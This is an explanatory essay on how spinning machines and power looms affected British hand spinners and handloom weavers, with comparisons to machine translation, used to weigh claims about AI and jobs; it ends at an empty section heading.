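# What the Industrial Revolution and machine translation show about AI and jobs

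## What is being compared, and how can a machine change the number of jobs?

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from hand production to powered machinery and factories, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Machine translation is the use of computers to convert text from one human language to another. People who argue about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will take over paid work often point to one or the other. In both cases, machines began doing work that many people did for a living, and enough time has passed to examine the results.

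To make cloth, spinners twist raw fibre into yarn and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom. In the mid-eighteenth century, British families did much of this work by hand at home. Spinning was mechanised first. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) dates the spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once, to the 1760s, and other spinning machines followed in the 1770s. Power looms, which ran on water or steam, spread from the early 1800s, roughly a generation later according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* Many hand spinners lost their work, and some took up weaving. Handloom weavers prospered for a while, but then their pay collapsed.

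The translation episode is much shorter. Google launched its free translation service in 2006, and for the first decade the software pieced sentences together from stored words and phrases. In 2016, as CGTN's *Career crisis for translators in the AI era* recounts, Google moved to neural machine translation, in which a neural network trained on pairs of translated texts produces the new sentence. Microsoft announced in March 2018 that its system had reached "human parity" with professional translators. DeCamp examines that claim in *What Does It Mean for Artificial Intelligence to Achieve Parity*. ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that also translates, came out in late 2022. It is built on the transformer, a design that Google first used for translation in 2017, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

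People draw opposite conclusions from this history, and some find it reassuring. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the past as evidence that technology makes lives better. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts that Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 for fear that it would make beggars of her subjects, and that John Maynard Keynes named this worry "technological unemployment" in 1930, meaning a lasting lack of work because machines replace workers faster than other jobs appear. Translators are the modern example. A 2018 article published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ pointed out that more of them had work than ever before.

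The other camp takes the textile workers as a warning. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, retell how the economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, aware of the weavers' distress, he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that it could make part of the population redundant.

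### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Machines usually take over individual tasks within a job rather than the whole job at once. The United Nations' labour agency, the ILO (2007), defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, whether for an employer or in self-employment, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar. For example, drafting a German translation of a contract is a task. A freelance translator's job might include drafting the translation, checking the legal terms, asking the client questions and taking responsibility for the result. Everyone with a similar job belongs to the occupation of translator.

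Forecasts go wrong when they jump from the first level to the third. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. Medical imaging software did spread, but demand for radiologists has risen. Chicago Booth Review distinguishes the task of reading a scan from the job of radiology. Radiologists also check what they see against the patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report.

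The choice of level also changes the numbers. When the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn allowed for differences in tasks within each occupation, their estimate of the share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to between 9% and 14% across the rich countries of the OECD, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and could attribute the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation.

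This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an occupation can stay on the census list after most of its workers have gone. By Bessen's own figures, the number of production workers in American broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports. Both findings also predate the current generation of AI systems, which can do far more of the tasks in an office job.

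### Displacement, cheaper output and new work

Acemoglu and fellow economist Pascual Restrepo built the framework that most economists now use to add up a machine's effects on employment. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, applies the framework's three forces to AI.

Displacement is the direct effect. The machine does the task, so people lose that work. When an AI system answers customers' enquiries, a firm needs fewer hours from human agents to handle the same number of enquiries.

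A machine can also increase the demand for workers by lowering the price of a product. People then buy more of it, and the tasks that the machine cannot do have to grow with the output. The people who gain may not be the ones who lose. The jenny made yarn cheap, which made cloth cheap, and the extra demand for cloth raised the wages of weavers, who still worked by hand. Economists would call the jenny a substitute for spinners, because it lowered demand for them, and a complement to weavers, because it raised demand for them.

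The third force is new work, meaning tasks and occupations that did not exist before the technology arrived. Kishtainy gives telephone operators and software designers as past examples; *AI and jobs* adds app developers and drone pilots. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a study of eight decades of US job titles, which found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. That finding doesn't show whether workers displaced by machines got any of those jobs, or how long they waited.

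The three forces in the framework need not balance. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that a machine's productivity alone is not enough to infer the net effect on employment and wages. In Kishtainy's account, displacement dominated the early decades of industrial Britain, and new work became a stronger force only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

### The arithmetic of cheaper output

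For a single industry, the contest between displacement and cheaper output comes down to a short calculation. The labour that the industry needs (L) equals the quantity it produces (Q) multiplied by the hours of work in each unit (h):

L = Q × h

Suppose a machine halves the hours per unit, and the price halves as well. What happens next depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^e. Half the hours on each unit then gives a change in labour of

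2^e × ½ = 2^(e − 1)

A trade that sells 1,000 pieces of cloth a week at ten hours apiece needs 10,000 hours of work. If a new machine cuts the work to five hours a piece, the effect on total hours depends on the elasticity, e. If e is 1.5, sales rise to about 2,828 pieces and the trade needs about 14,140 hours, 41% more than before. If e is 0.5, sales rise only to about 1,414 pieces and the trade needs about 7,070 hours, 29% less than before. If e is exactly 1, sales double to 2,000 pieces and the trade still needs 10,000 hours.

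Elasticity changes as the price falls, however, which Bessen explains with the example of cloth. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes, and a lower price brings in many more uses. Once cloth is cheap enough for draperies, few new uses remain. His estimates for American cotton, which he calls very rough, put the elasticity at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. At the 1810 elasticity, the machine in the example would more than double the labour needed, and at the 1995 elasticity it would cut the labour almost by half. This fits the long rise and fall of employment in the industry. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold.

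The formula also assumes that incomes and wages hold steady, and that sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers, which takes strong competition and a machine that costs almost nothing to run. If the price in the example fell by a quarter instead of a half, an elasticity of 1.5 would no longer keep hours from falling. Sales would rise by 54%, and the trade would need 23% fewer hours.

It also assumes that every unit still takes some human time. Bessen is explicit that where machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer affects employment. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for whole posts. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts more work, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. The rise shrank to 0.7 and 0.3 points only at elasticities of 4 and 8, where firms grew fast enough to put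 the AI into new posts and leave people in theirs. Other model settings would give other numbers. But anyone who expects cheap AI services to create jobs the way cheap cotton did has to explain what work people will still do.

### How many, how well paid, what kind, how fast

"Machines hurt the weavers" could mean that there were fewer of them, that they earned less, that their work got worse, or that these changes happened too quickly for them to adjust. People debating AI treat these claims as one, but some can be true when others are false.

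The number of jobs in an occupation and its pay can move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers changed a lot between 1980 and 2018. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Stock and inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

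Their explanation depends on which tasks the computer took over. It did the accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping and left them with problems that need training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could earn more. It took over the skilled part of the inventory clerks' work, such as computing prices, and left counting and stacking, which almost anyone can do. In an account from MIT Sloan, Thompson sees the same pattern in taxi driving, where wages fell and the number of drivers grew greatly after satellite navigation arrived. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Either way, a headcount would have given the wrong idea of how each group fared.

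A headcount doesn't show changes in the kind of work people do. A weaver who leaves a loom at home for a factory still counts as one textile worker, and a translator who now corrects machine translations instead of writing her own still counts as one translator. A headcount also misses changes in hours. By the ILO's definition, a freelancer with half as many commissions as last year still has a job.

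The speed of a decline affects how many people are dismissed. An occupation that loses half its jobs over forty years shrinks by about 1.7% a year. If careers last forty years and ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of its members retire each year, so it could shrink that far without dismissing anybody. If the same loss happens over five years, the occupation shrinks by about 13% a year, and most of the loss falls on people in mid-career.

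The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to, because the reassuring one is mostly talking about the total number of jobs over two centuries, and the warning one about the pay of particular workers over a few decades. Kishtainy accepts both that two hundred years of new technology have not brought ever-rising unemployment and that real wages (pay adjusted for prices) stagnated in the early decades of industrial Britain even as output per worker rose.

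### Why a count of jobs needs a counterfactual

To find a machine's effect on the number of jobs in an occupation, we compare the actual number with the number there would have been without the machine. Suppose an occupation had 50,000 members before a machine arrived and has 60,000 ten years later. If growing trade would have raised the number to 75,000 without the machine, the machine reduced it by 15,000, even though the occupation grew. If the number would have reached only 55,000, the machine added 5,000. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the machine, and researchers have to estimate it because no census records it.

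The growth in jobs for translators and radiologists, the two favourite modern examples, doesn't show what effect software had, because other causes also raised demand. The number of US jobs for translators and interpreters grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, but Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs for translators?* (2024) attributes the growth largely to globalisation. Demand for radiologists has risen partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Job losses can also have causes other than machines, as when American textile jobs were lost to imports.

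The usual way to estimate a counterfactual is to find a similar group that the machine did not reach. If translators' jobs grew by, say, 10% where machine translation spread widely and by 16% where it hardly spread, the six-point gap is an estimate of its effect. Economists call this difference-in-differences. In a related study, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets with more and fewer industrial robots. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* reports their finding that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

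Such an estimate is only as reliable as its comparison group, which displaced workers often join. A study comparing hand spinners with handloom weavers in 1780s Britain would have had this problem, because cheap yarn was creating weaving jobs and former spinners were taking some of them.

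## What happened to the hand spinners?

About 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun yarn by hand around 1770, the economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in the journal *Past & Present*. Spinning probably occupied more people than any other work outside farming. By the 1830s factories had taken it over entirely, and Schneider argues that many of the women who lost the work found too little to replace it. If he is right, technology has caused large-scale unemployment at least once, which many economists doubt.

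### Spinning at home

Hand spinners used a wheel to draw out and twist wool, flax or cotton into yarn. Men did not spin. One handloom weaver could need yarn from as many as ten spinners, so most textile workers were women, as the economic historian Joyce Burnette points out. A merchant usually supplied the fibre and paid by the pound for the yarn the spinner brought back.

Hand spinners were poorly paid. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider reconstructed their pay from the accounts of merchants, parishes and workhouses. According to one Essex merchant's cashbook, a Widow Watson brought in 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759, usually a pound at a time. By their estimate, a full-time wool spinner produced about 2.5 pounds of yarn a week, and most spinners earned three or four pence a day. In the 1750s, casual work paid men about eleven pence a day and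 women about six.

Spinning was still worth having because it filled the months when there was no other work. Spinners often left the wheel at harvest and worked harder at it in winter, according to Humphries and Schneider. In a 1794 text reproduced by Fordham University, a critic of spinning factories observed that a girl who spun in her mother's cottage also nursed the young children and gleaned in the fields. Many married women seem to have spun full-time, though, since in the surviving accounts they spun at most about a quarter less than single women. Humphries and Schneider credit the historian Craig Muldrew (2011), in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, with showing how large the trade was. He estimated that it often brought in more than a third of a poor family's income.

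### The jenny, the water frame and the mule

A spinner at a spinning wheel made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of 1764 had a row of spindles, so she could make several at once. She still worked by hand, cranking a single wheel to turn all the spindles and moving a bar with her other hand to draw out the threads together.

Richard Arkwright's water frame of 1769 also drew out the fibre. Its rollers turned in pairs, each pair faster than the one before, which stretched the fibre thinner before a spindle twisted it. The machine needed neither a skilled spinner nor human power, so a water wheel, and later a steam engine, could drive many spindles at once. Workers fed the machine and mended broken threads. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined rollers with a moving carriage and made finer yarn than the earlier machines.

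Schneider estimates that output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Humphries and Schneider judge that demand for yarn grew far too little in the short run to make up for this, and that job losses reached the hundreds of thousands by the early nineteenth century.

Cotton spinning was mechanised first because it was the easiest to mechanise. Cotton fibres are fairly even and cling together when rollers pull them, whereas wool varies more and flax is long and stiff. Mills could not spin fine flax yarn well until they learned to wet the fibre first, a process that reached Leeds in 1825, according to Burnette. How early a hand spinner lost her work therefore depended a good deal on which fibre she spun.

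### Who got the factory jobs

The new mills needed few workers for the amount of yarn they made. By Schneider's figures, less than 1% of the British population in 1851 held factory jobs that the machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. That left women and children equal to about 7.5% of the population who needed other work. Some of them certainly found it, so this is not an unemployment rate. The textile industry as a whole also employed many more people than these factory jobs did. The 1851 census, which Burnette considers a poor guide to women's work, listed 635,000 women in textiles of all kinds, about 8% of the women it counted. But that was eighty years after the machines arrived, and much of the work was in other parts of the country.

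A woman who did get into a mill earned more. Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory pay in the 1790s was probably about twice the long-run average for hand spinning. But distance was one barrier. Hand spinners lived all over Britain, many of them in East Anglia and the West Country, while the early mills stood beside rivers in places such as the Peak District and the later, steam-driven ones clustered in towns. Age was another barrier. In figures that a factory inquiry collected in 1833, 57% of the workers were female, but only a third of those women and girls were 21 or older.

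Men took over mule spinning, the best-paid spinning work. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024), a study of one early adopter's business records from 1788 to 1792, attributes this mainly to the strength needed to work a mule by hand. Later, violence helped keep women out. Glasgow manufacturers told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that one firm had built mules small enough for women, and that male spinners had attacked the women until the firm replaced them with men. The manufacturers were not neutral, since they were fighting the men's union, but Burnette also counts such attacks among the reasons mule spinning became a male trade.

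In a few places, other home industries replaced the lost work. Around 1800, a woman could earn four to six shillings a week plaiting straw for hats, while six days of spinning earned two shillings or less. Straw plaiting also declined after trade with the Continent became freer in the 1820s.

### The dispute over numbers and earnings

Nobody counted the spinners at the time. Historians estimate their number by dividing the yarn that Britain produced by the amount one spinner could make, so their estimates depend on how fast they think she worked. Muldrew assumed six pounds of yarn a week for traditional woollens and 2.5 for finer cloth, and estimated that over a million women and children were spinning by 1750. Humphries and Schneider used slower speeds from the account books and estimated 1.18 to 1.38 million for the 1770s. Schneider's newer figure of 700,000 is deliberately cautious. Even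 so, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of his article, puts the share of women and children in spinning at up to 20%.

Robert Allen, an economic historian, disagrees with Humphries and Schneider about what the spinners earned. He argues that Britain mechanised first because its labour was expensive, and his wage series for spinners rose to twelve pence a day in the early 1770s. Humphries and Schneider collected over 2,500 wage observations and found no such rise. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that their data have little value for understanding why anyone would mechanise, and offered new evidence for his figures. Humphries and Schneider responded that he had dropped the twelve-pence peak, and asked how many real spinners had been as "sturdy" and "hardworking" as the one in his calculations.

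How fast hand spinners worked matters a great deal for explaining why the jenny appeared when it did, but less for measuring the income lost when it arrived. The total that merchants paid for spinning was the weight of yarn multiplied by the price per pound. If spinners were slower, more women shared that total and each earned less. The households that had shared this money lost it whether the spinners were fast or slow.

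### What the parishes reported

Britain collected no unemployment statistics, so Schneider worked from what people wrote about the jobs open to women. He analysed more than 200 qualitative sources and based most of his argument on three large surveys.

Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770. Women could readily find work at that time, and Young or his correspondents mentioned spinning in more than half of the places they described. Frederick Eden's 1797 study of the poor covered fewer places, and women's work was scarce or seasonal in only a handful of them. The commission that investigated the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, reported in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered its questions, 34% had little or irregular work for women, 14% had none, and 19%, including some of the 34%, described the work as seasonal.

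The surveys covered different places, so differences between them might only reflect which villages each included. To address this, Schneider compared the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, though in one it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none reported any spinning. Half had only little or irregular work for women, and in more than 20% it was seasonal. This is the pattern to expect if women had lost the job that kept them employed through the winter.

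Matching does not account for everything else that changed in sixty years. Burnette says women lost farm work over the same period, as enclosure of common land created larger farms and the scythe, which women did not use, replaced the sickle at harvest. The loss was worst in the grain-growing east. East Anglia had also been a centre of hand spinning, so many of the same villages suffered both losses, and the two cannot be separated using percentages from 1834. There is also no comparison group, because factory yarn eventually displaced hand spinners everywhere. The best evidence about the cause is that officials in a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. They may have remembered the old days too fondly, but they had little reason to invent that explanation.

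The 1834 figures also leave out roughly nine in ten of the 15,000 or so parishes and townships in England and Wales. If places with heavy relief bills were more likely to answer, 34% is too high for the country as a whole. Eden's survey fits a slower decline, with wool and flax following cotton, better than a sudden collapse, because the jenny was over thirty years old when he found so few places short of work. The 2023 version of Schneider's study dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s.

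### Has technological unemployment ever occurred?

The best-known case against Schneider's conclusion predates his article. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth accept that machinery can put people out of work for a time, but deny that it did so on a large scale during the Industrial Revolution. Joel Mokyr, the senior author, has since won the Nobel prize in economics, and his view is close to the standard one in the profession.

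Mokyr and colleagues base part of their argument on what workers complained about. Critics of the early factories objected to long hours and miserable conditions, which would be odd if the main problem was a shortage of work. The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had several grievances, and in Nottingham they cared more about low wages and work practices than about mechanisation. Mokyr and colleagues also stress the jobs that machines created, from mechanics and factory supervisors to telegraph operators. They acknowledge the suffering of the handloom weavers and frame knitters, but describe that transition as largely over within a generation.

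Very little of this concerns the hand spinners. A girl in a Lancashire mill could work thirteen hours a day while a labourer's wife in Suffolk had no paid work all winter. The Luddite riots came a generation after the attacks on spinning machines in the 1770s. The telegraph offices of the 1850s came too late to help a woman who lost her spinning work in 1790, though one might have employed her grandson.

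In a summary for the London School of Economics, Mokyr and his co-authors wrote that there is "scant evidence of widespread, long-term idle labour". Until recently, that was a fair description of the statistics. Schneider replies that the evidence was scant because nobody had tried to measure the loss. Women made a living from several kinds of work and left few records of it. When one kind disappeared, most became underemployed rather than visibly jobless.

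The parish replies do not prove that machines reduced the demand for labour across the whole economy. But Schneider has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether a large group of workers lost their living to machines and went decades without an adequate replacement, though nobody can say how many women were affected.

### Did women leave paid work by choice?

The parish figures would mean something different if women stopped working because they no longer needed the money. Ivy Pinchbeck, a pioneering historian of women's work, argued in 1930 that higher family incomes had allowed some wives to leave paid work, and that women gained from this overall. Some economists also treat the male breadwinner family, in which the husband earns and the wife keeps house, as a choice couples made once men's wages rose.

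Household budgets from the period give this view some support. In the figures Burnette reproduces, 66% of working-class wives had an occupation or some earnings between 1787 and 1815, and 62% did between 1821 and 1840, a small drop for a period of supposed mass unemployment. The share fell from 55% to 22% among the wives of better-paid farm workers and stayed at 85% among the wives of the worst-paid, roughly what one would expect if women stopped working when they could afford to. But the series begins after the machines had arrived. Wives also count as working if they earned anything at all, so a woman who lost her winter spinning but kept a few weeks of harvest work would still be included.

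The timing is harder to explain as women's choice. Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, point out that spinning disappeared before men's earnings had risen by much. Families came to depend on a husband's wage that often could not support them, and many turned to the parish for relief. People at the time widely blamed the loss of spinning for the soaring cost of that relief. The 1834 replies also describe how much work was available to women, not how many women wanted it. Some wives no doubt gave up work gladly, but that cannot explain why so many parishes had so little work for women.

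Schneider thinks the loss of hand spinning probably helped to push women out of paid work in the nineteenth century, and was an important reason why their employment in Britain did not return to pre-industrial levels until the 1980s. This is more speculative than his findings about the parishes, because many other things affected women's work over those 150 years.

Schneider warns that the case is atypical. Few occupations have employed so large a share of a country's workers, and few machines have raised output per worker a hundredfold in seventy years. He says most new technologies have not caused disruption on this scale. However, he and his colleague Jonathan Jayes have found other notable cases of machines replacing workers, and some of these cases led to long-term unemployment.

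## What happened to the handloom weavers?

Cheap yarn from the spinning mills made many handloom weavers prosperous between about 1780 and 1800. By 1820 their real wages had fallen to roughly a quarter of the peak, and in the 1830s their numbers fell too as power looms replaced them. Much of the fall in pay came before Britain had many power looms, although people usually blame the power loom for the whole decline.

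### The boom in hand weaving

Handloom weavers made cloth by passing yarn from side to side through threads stretched along a loom. During the eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn far cheaper to produce. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work early in the century and about 300 hours by 1795. Weavers had no comparable machine, so merchants with yarn to use competed for them. The number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

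William Radcliffe, who rose from weaver to manufacturer, remembered people knocking windows into barns and cart-houses to make room for looms. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, quotes his estimate that a weaving family earned 40 to 120 shillings a week. The best-paid weavers made muslin, a fine, light cotton. According to Chapman's *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904), some of them delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts, and objected to other tradesmen using their rooms at the pub.

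Radcliffe was an employer looking back on his youth. Not everyone shared in the good times. A diarist in Oldham wrote in August 1793 that weavers of fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, could hardly earn the necessities of life. Chapman suggests that coarse weaving suffered early because anyone could learn it quickly and because people who failed at finer work fell back on it.

### How far pay fell

The standard figures for weavers' pay come from the statistician G. H. Wood, who compiled them in 1910. In 1806 a handloom weaver in cotton earned about 240 pence a week, or one pound. This fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830. Cotton factory workers, including spinners as well as weavers, earned 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820. In fourteen years, handloom weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less.

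Those figures are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for changes in prices. Acemoglu and Johnson convert them to real wages using a price index by Robert Allen. Handloom weavers' real pay also more than halved between 1806 and 1820, while factory workers' fell by about 10%. Weavers' pay had already dropped before Wood's series begins, so their loss since the 1790s was about three-quarters.

A parliamentary committee measured the same decline by calculating how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay would buy, and averaging the four. The average was 281 pounds in the years 1797 to 1804, 131 pounds in 1811 to 1818 and 83 pounds by the early 1830s. Chapman considers these figures an extreme case, but thinks they were roughly true of a large part of the trade.

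Weekly pay probably understates how much worse off weavers were. Merchants paid by the piece, and as the rate fell, weavers worked longer. In the good years they reportedly worked four days a week for 40 shillings, and by the 1830s they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. But much of the evidence comes from inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, so they had a reason to exaggerate their hardship. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same poverty. The hardship was also uneven. Around 1840, weavers on the most difficult cloths still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while some of the worst-paid earned five or six.

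Historians do not dispute that handloom weavers' pay fell. Acemoglu and Johnson quote Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers*, a detailed study of the Lancashire cotton trade, which calls the decline in money rates between the 1790s and the 1830s "spectacular".

The number of weavers kept rising to about 240,000 in 1820 and stayed there until 1831. Handloom weavers outnumbered all the factory workers in cotton until 1833, according to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a short summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research. The number of people in the trade therefore showed little sign of trouble for a quarter of a century after pay began to collapse.

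### Did the power loom cause the collapse?

The same summary attributes the fall to the power loom, which it says spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820. But there seem to have been too few power looms to explain the earlier part of the fall.

| Year | Power looms in Britain | Handloom weavers in cotton | Handloom weavers' weekly pay (nominal pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | very few | 184,000 | 240 |
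| 1813 | 2,400 | 212,000 | – |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 240,000 | 99 |
| 1829 | 55,500 | about 240,000 | 75 (in 1830) |
| 1833 | 100,000 | 200,000 to 250,000 | – |

These counts are rough, and the last is an estimate based on the number of weaving factory workers. But the 1813 figure would have to be off by a large factor to change the argument.

Edmund Cartwright had patented a power loom in the 1780s, when manufacturers feared there would be too few weavers to use all the new yarn. His machine and its early successors lost money, partly because the loom had to stop whenever the warp needed another coat of strengthening paste. Radcliffe and a mechanic, Thomas Johnson, solved this in 1803 and 1804 by treating the warp before it went into the loom. Even then, manufacturers were slow to buy power looms.

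By a rough calculation, the 2,400 power looms of 1813 could have taken less than a tenth of hand weavers' work. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, judged that a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom in the first decade of the nineteenth century and up to seven and a half times as fast by the mid-1820s. Even at the later speed, the looms of 1813 would have done the work of 18,000 hand weavers at most. At the earlier speed, they would have done the work of about one weaver in ninety.

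Yet handloom weavers' pay had already fallen a long way by 1815, when power looms were still rare. Acemoglu and Johnson put the average for all cotton workers at 200 pence a week in 1806 and 150 pence in 1815. If factory pay stayed at about 120 pence, handloom weavers must have earned about 165 pence in 1815, so roughly half of the fall from 240 to 99 pence had happened by then. The parliamentary committee's figures for money wages also fell by a quarter between 1797–1804 and 1804–11, when hand weavers made almost all British cotton cloth.

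The case is less clear for 1820. At the faster speed, 14,150 power looms could have replaced 106,000 hand weavers, but at the slower speed only about 14,000. A small number of machines can also reduce everyone's pay if their owners sell cloth so cheaply that hand weavers have to match the price. But that requires the machines to be much cheaper to run than hand labour, and in 1819 John Kennedy, a leading Manchester cotton spinner, wrote that it was still doubtful whether the labour saved made up for the cost of the power and machinery.

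### Too many weavers, war and peace

The best explanation for the early fall in weavers' pay is that too many people took up weaving. A beginner could learn plain work quickly and rent a loom, so the high pay of the 1790s attracted workers from worse-paid trades. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a witness who said the weavers' troubles began when master spinners with spare yarn found labourers willing to weave it for less. The number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. Much of their pay in the boom had been due to their scarcity, so they would have lost some of it even if nobody had invented a power loom. It is impossible to say how much, because there was no similar group of weavers whom the machines never reached.

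Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which disrupted trade and made things worse for the weavers. About 10,000 of them went on strike in 1813. *The Industrial Revolution* rules out machinery as the cause of their distress then, because the power loom was still at an early stage. Chapman does not think the war explains the whole collapse, since the weavers' position got worse after it ended.

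His objection is a good one, but peace may also have hurt the weavers by bringing more people into the trade. Soldiers and sailors came home needing work, and weaving was easy to enter. The number of handloom weavers grew by perhaps 40,000 between 1815 and 1820. Nobody recorded how many of them were veterans, so we don't know how much demobilisation contributed.

The dates of the worst pay cuts suggest that their causes changed. According to government commissioners who investigated the trade, the largest cuts after the war came in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. The cuts of 1816 and 1817 may have resulted from the return of the troops and the postwar slump. Those of 1826 and 1829 came after manufacturers installed power looms at a record rate in 1824 and 1825, though 1826 was also a year of general depression.

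The power loom therefore seems to have prolonged and deepened a fall in weavers' pay that had begun without it. From the 1820s it also prevented any recovery, because a manufacturer who needed more plain cloth could add power looms instead of paying weavers more.

Low pay in turn slowed the spread of the power loom by making it a poor investment. A commissioner named Symons, whom *The Industrial Revolution* quotes, observed around 1839 that power looms could already make many of the fabrics still woven by hand, and that hand weavers kept this work only because they worked for so little.

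### Why weavers stayed

Between 1800 and 1820, weavers had few other jobs to go to. In 1820, about 11,000 people worked in power-loom factories, compared with 240,000 at handlooms. Most cotton weavers lived in Lancashire, where no other industry was growing fast enough to employ them and machines already did the spinning. Going back to farming was also difficult, partly because enclosure had reduced the common land that poor families could use. Acemoglu and Johnson report Bythell's finding that weavers left the trade slowly until factory work of all kinds expanded in the 1820s.

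Some weavers were too poor to change their work. Weavers could sometimes earn more by making another fabric, and whole villages switched to linen. But Chapman records that others could not spare the few days needed to learn the new work, or the 20 shillings needed to refit a loom. Some had taken advances from their employers and could not get out of debt.

Many weavers also disliked the idea of factory work. *The Industrial Revolution* describes the hand weaver as clinging to his liberty even when his earnings were very low, and Landes thought this stubbornness explained why the trade shrank so slowly. Before the 1820s it cannot be the main reason, because there were few factory jobs for weavers to refuse. It is more convincing for the later years, when factories were hiring and paid better.

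W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner who reported in 1840, believed that young men were either earning better wages or leaving. He was most sorry for the old weavers, who had waited for better times until their sight and strength were failing and they could not start again. Their children had married and moved away.

A trade can shrink with much less suffering if young people stop joining it early enough. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) presents a study of English bootmakers based on census records from 1851 to 1911. Machines eliminated 152,000 craft jobs in bootmaking, while 144,000 new jobs appeared. Few established bootmakers were forced out, because most of the decline came from young men no longer entering the craft. In handloom weaving, newcomers kept arriving for at least twenty years after pay began to fall, so the trade had far more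 people in it when the power looms came.

### Work in the weaving factories

The power loom moved the shuttle by itself. The worker supplied fresh yarn and mended broken threads, and had to watch for breaks because the early machines kept running after a thread snapped. In 1834 one girl commonly looked after two looms. In some factories an adult and a child aged nine to eleven looked after three or four.

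Hardly any of the first power-loom weavers were men. As late as 1824, the only men in most weaving factories were the dressers, who prepared the warp. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that factories hired women and children because they were cheaper and easier to control. Chapman attributes the lack of men partly to the hand weavers' staying away. Whatever the reason, a man of forty who had spent his life at a handloom could not count on getting one of the jobs that the power loom created, and his daughter had a better chance of getting one than he did.

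How much skill the power loom made obsolete depends on the cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the displaced weavers as skilled artisans, but they also say that the trade did not generally need much skill. Each description fits some of the weavers. A newcomer could soon learn to weave plain calico, which the power loom took over first. Weaving muslin took expertise, and the power loom was only starting to take over such fine work in the 1830s.

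The loss of independence was more widespread. A weaver at home decided when to start and stop, and often worked with the whole family. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw on, describes children winding bobbins, older ones checking the cloth for faults, and people talking and singing as they worked. In a factory, the owner set the hours. Employers in the same area also had an understanding not to hire workers who had left one another's mills.

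Thompson's description fits the good years better than the bad ones. A weaver who had to work 16 hours a day to eat benefited little from the freedom to choose his hours. In the 1830s, factory workers were generally better paid than hand weavers, so the weavers who refused factory jobs gave up income to keep what independence they had left.

### Ricardo on machinery

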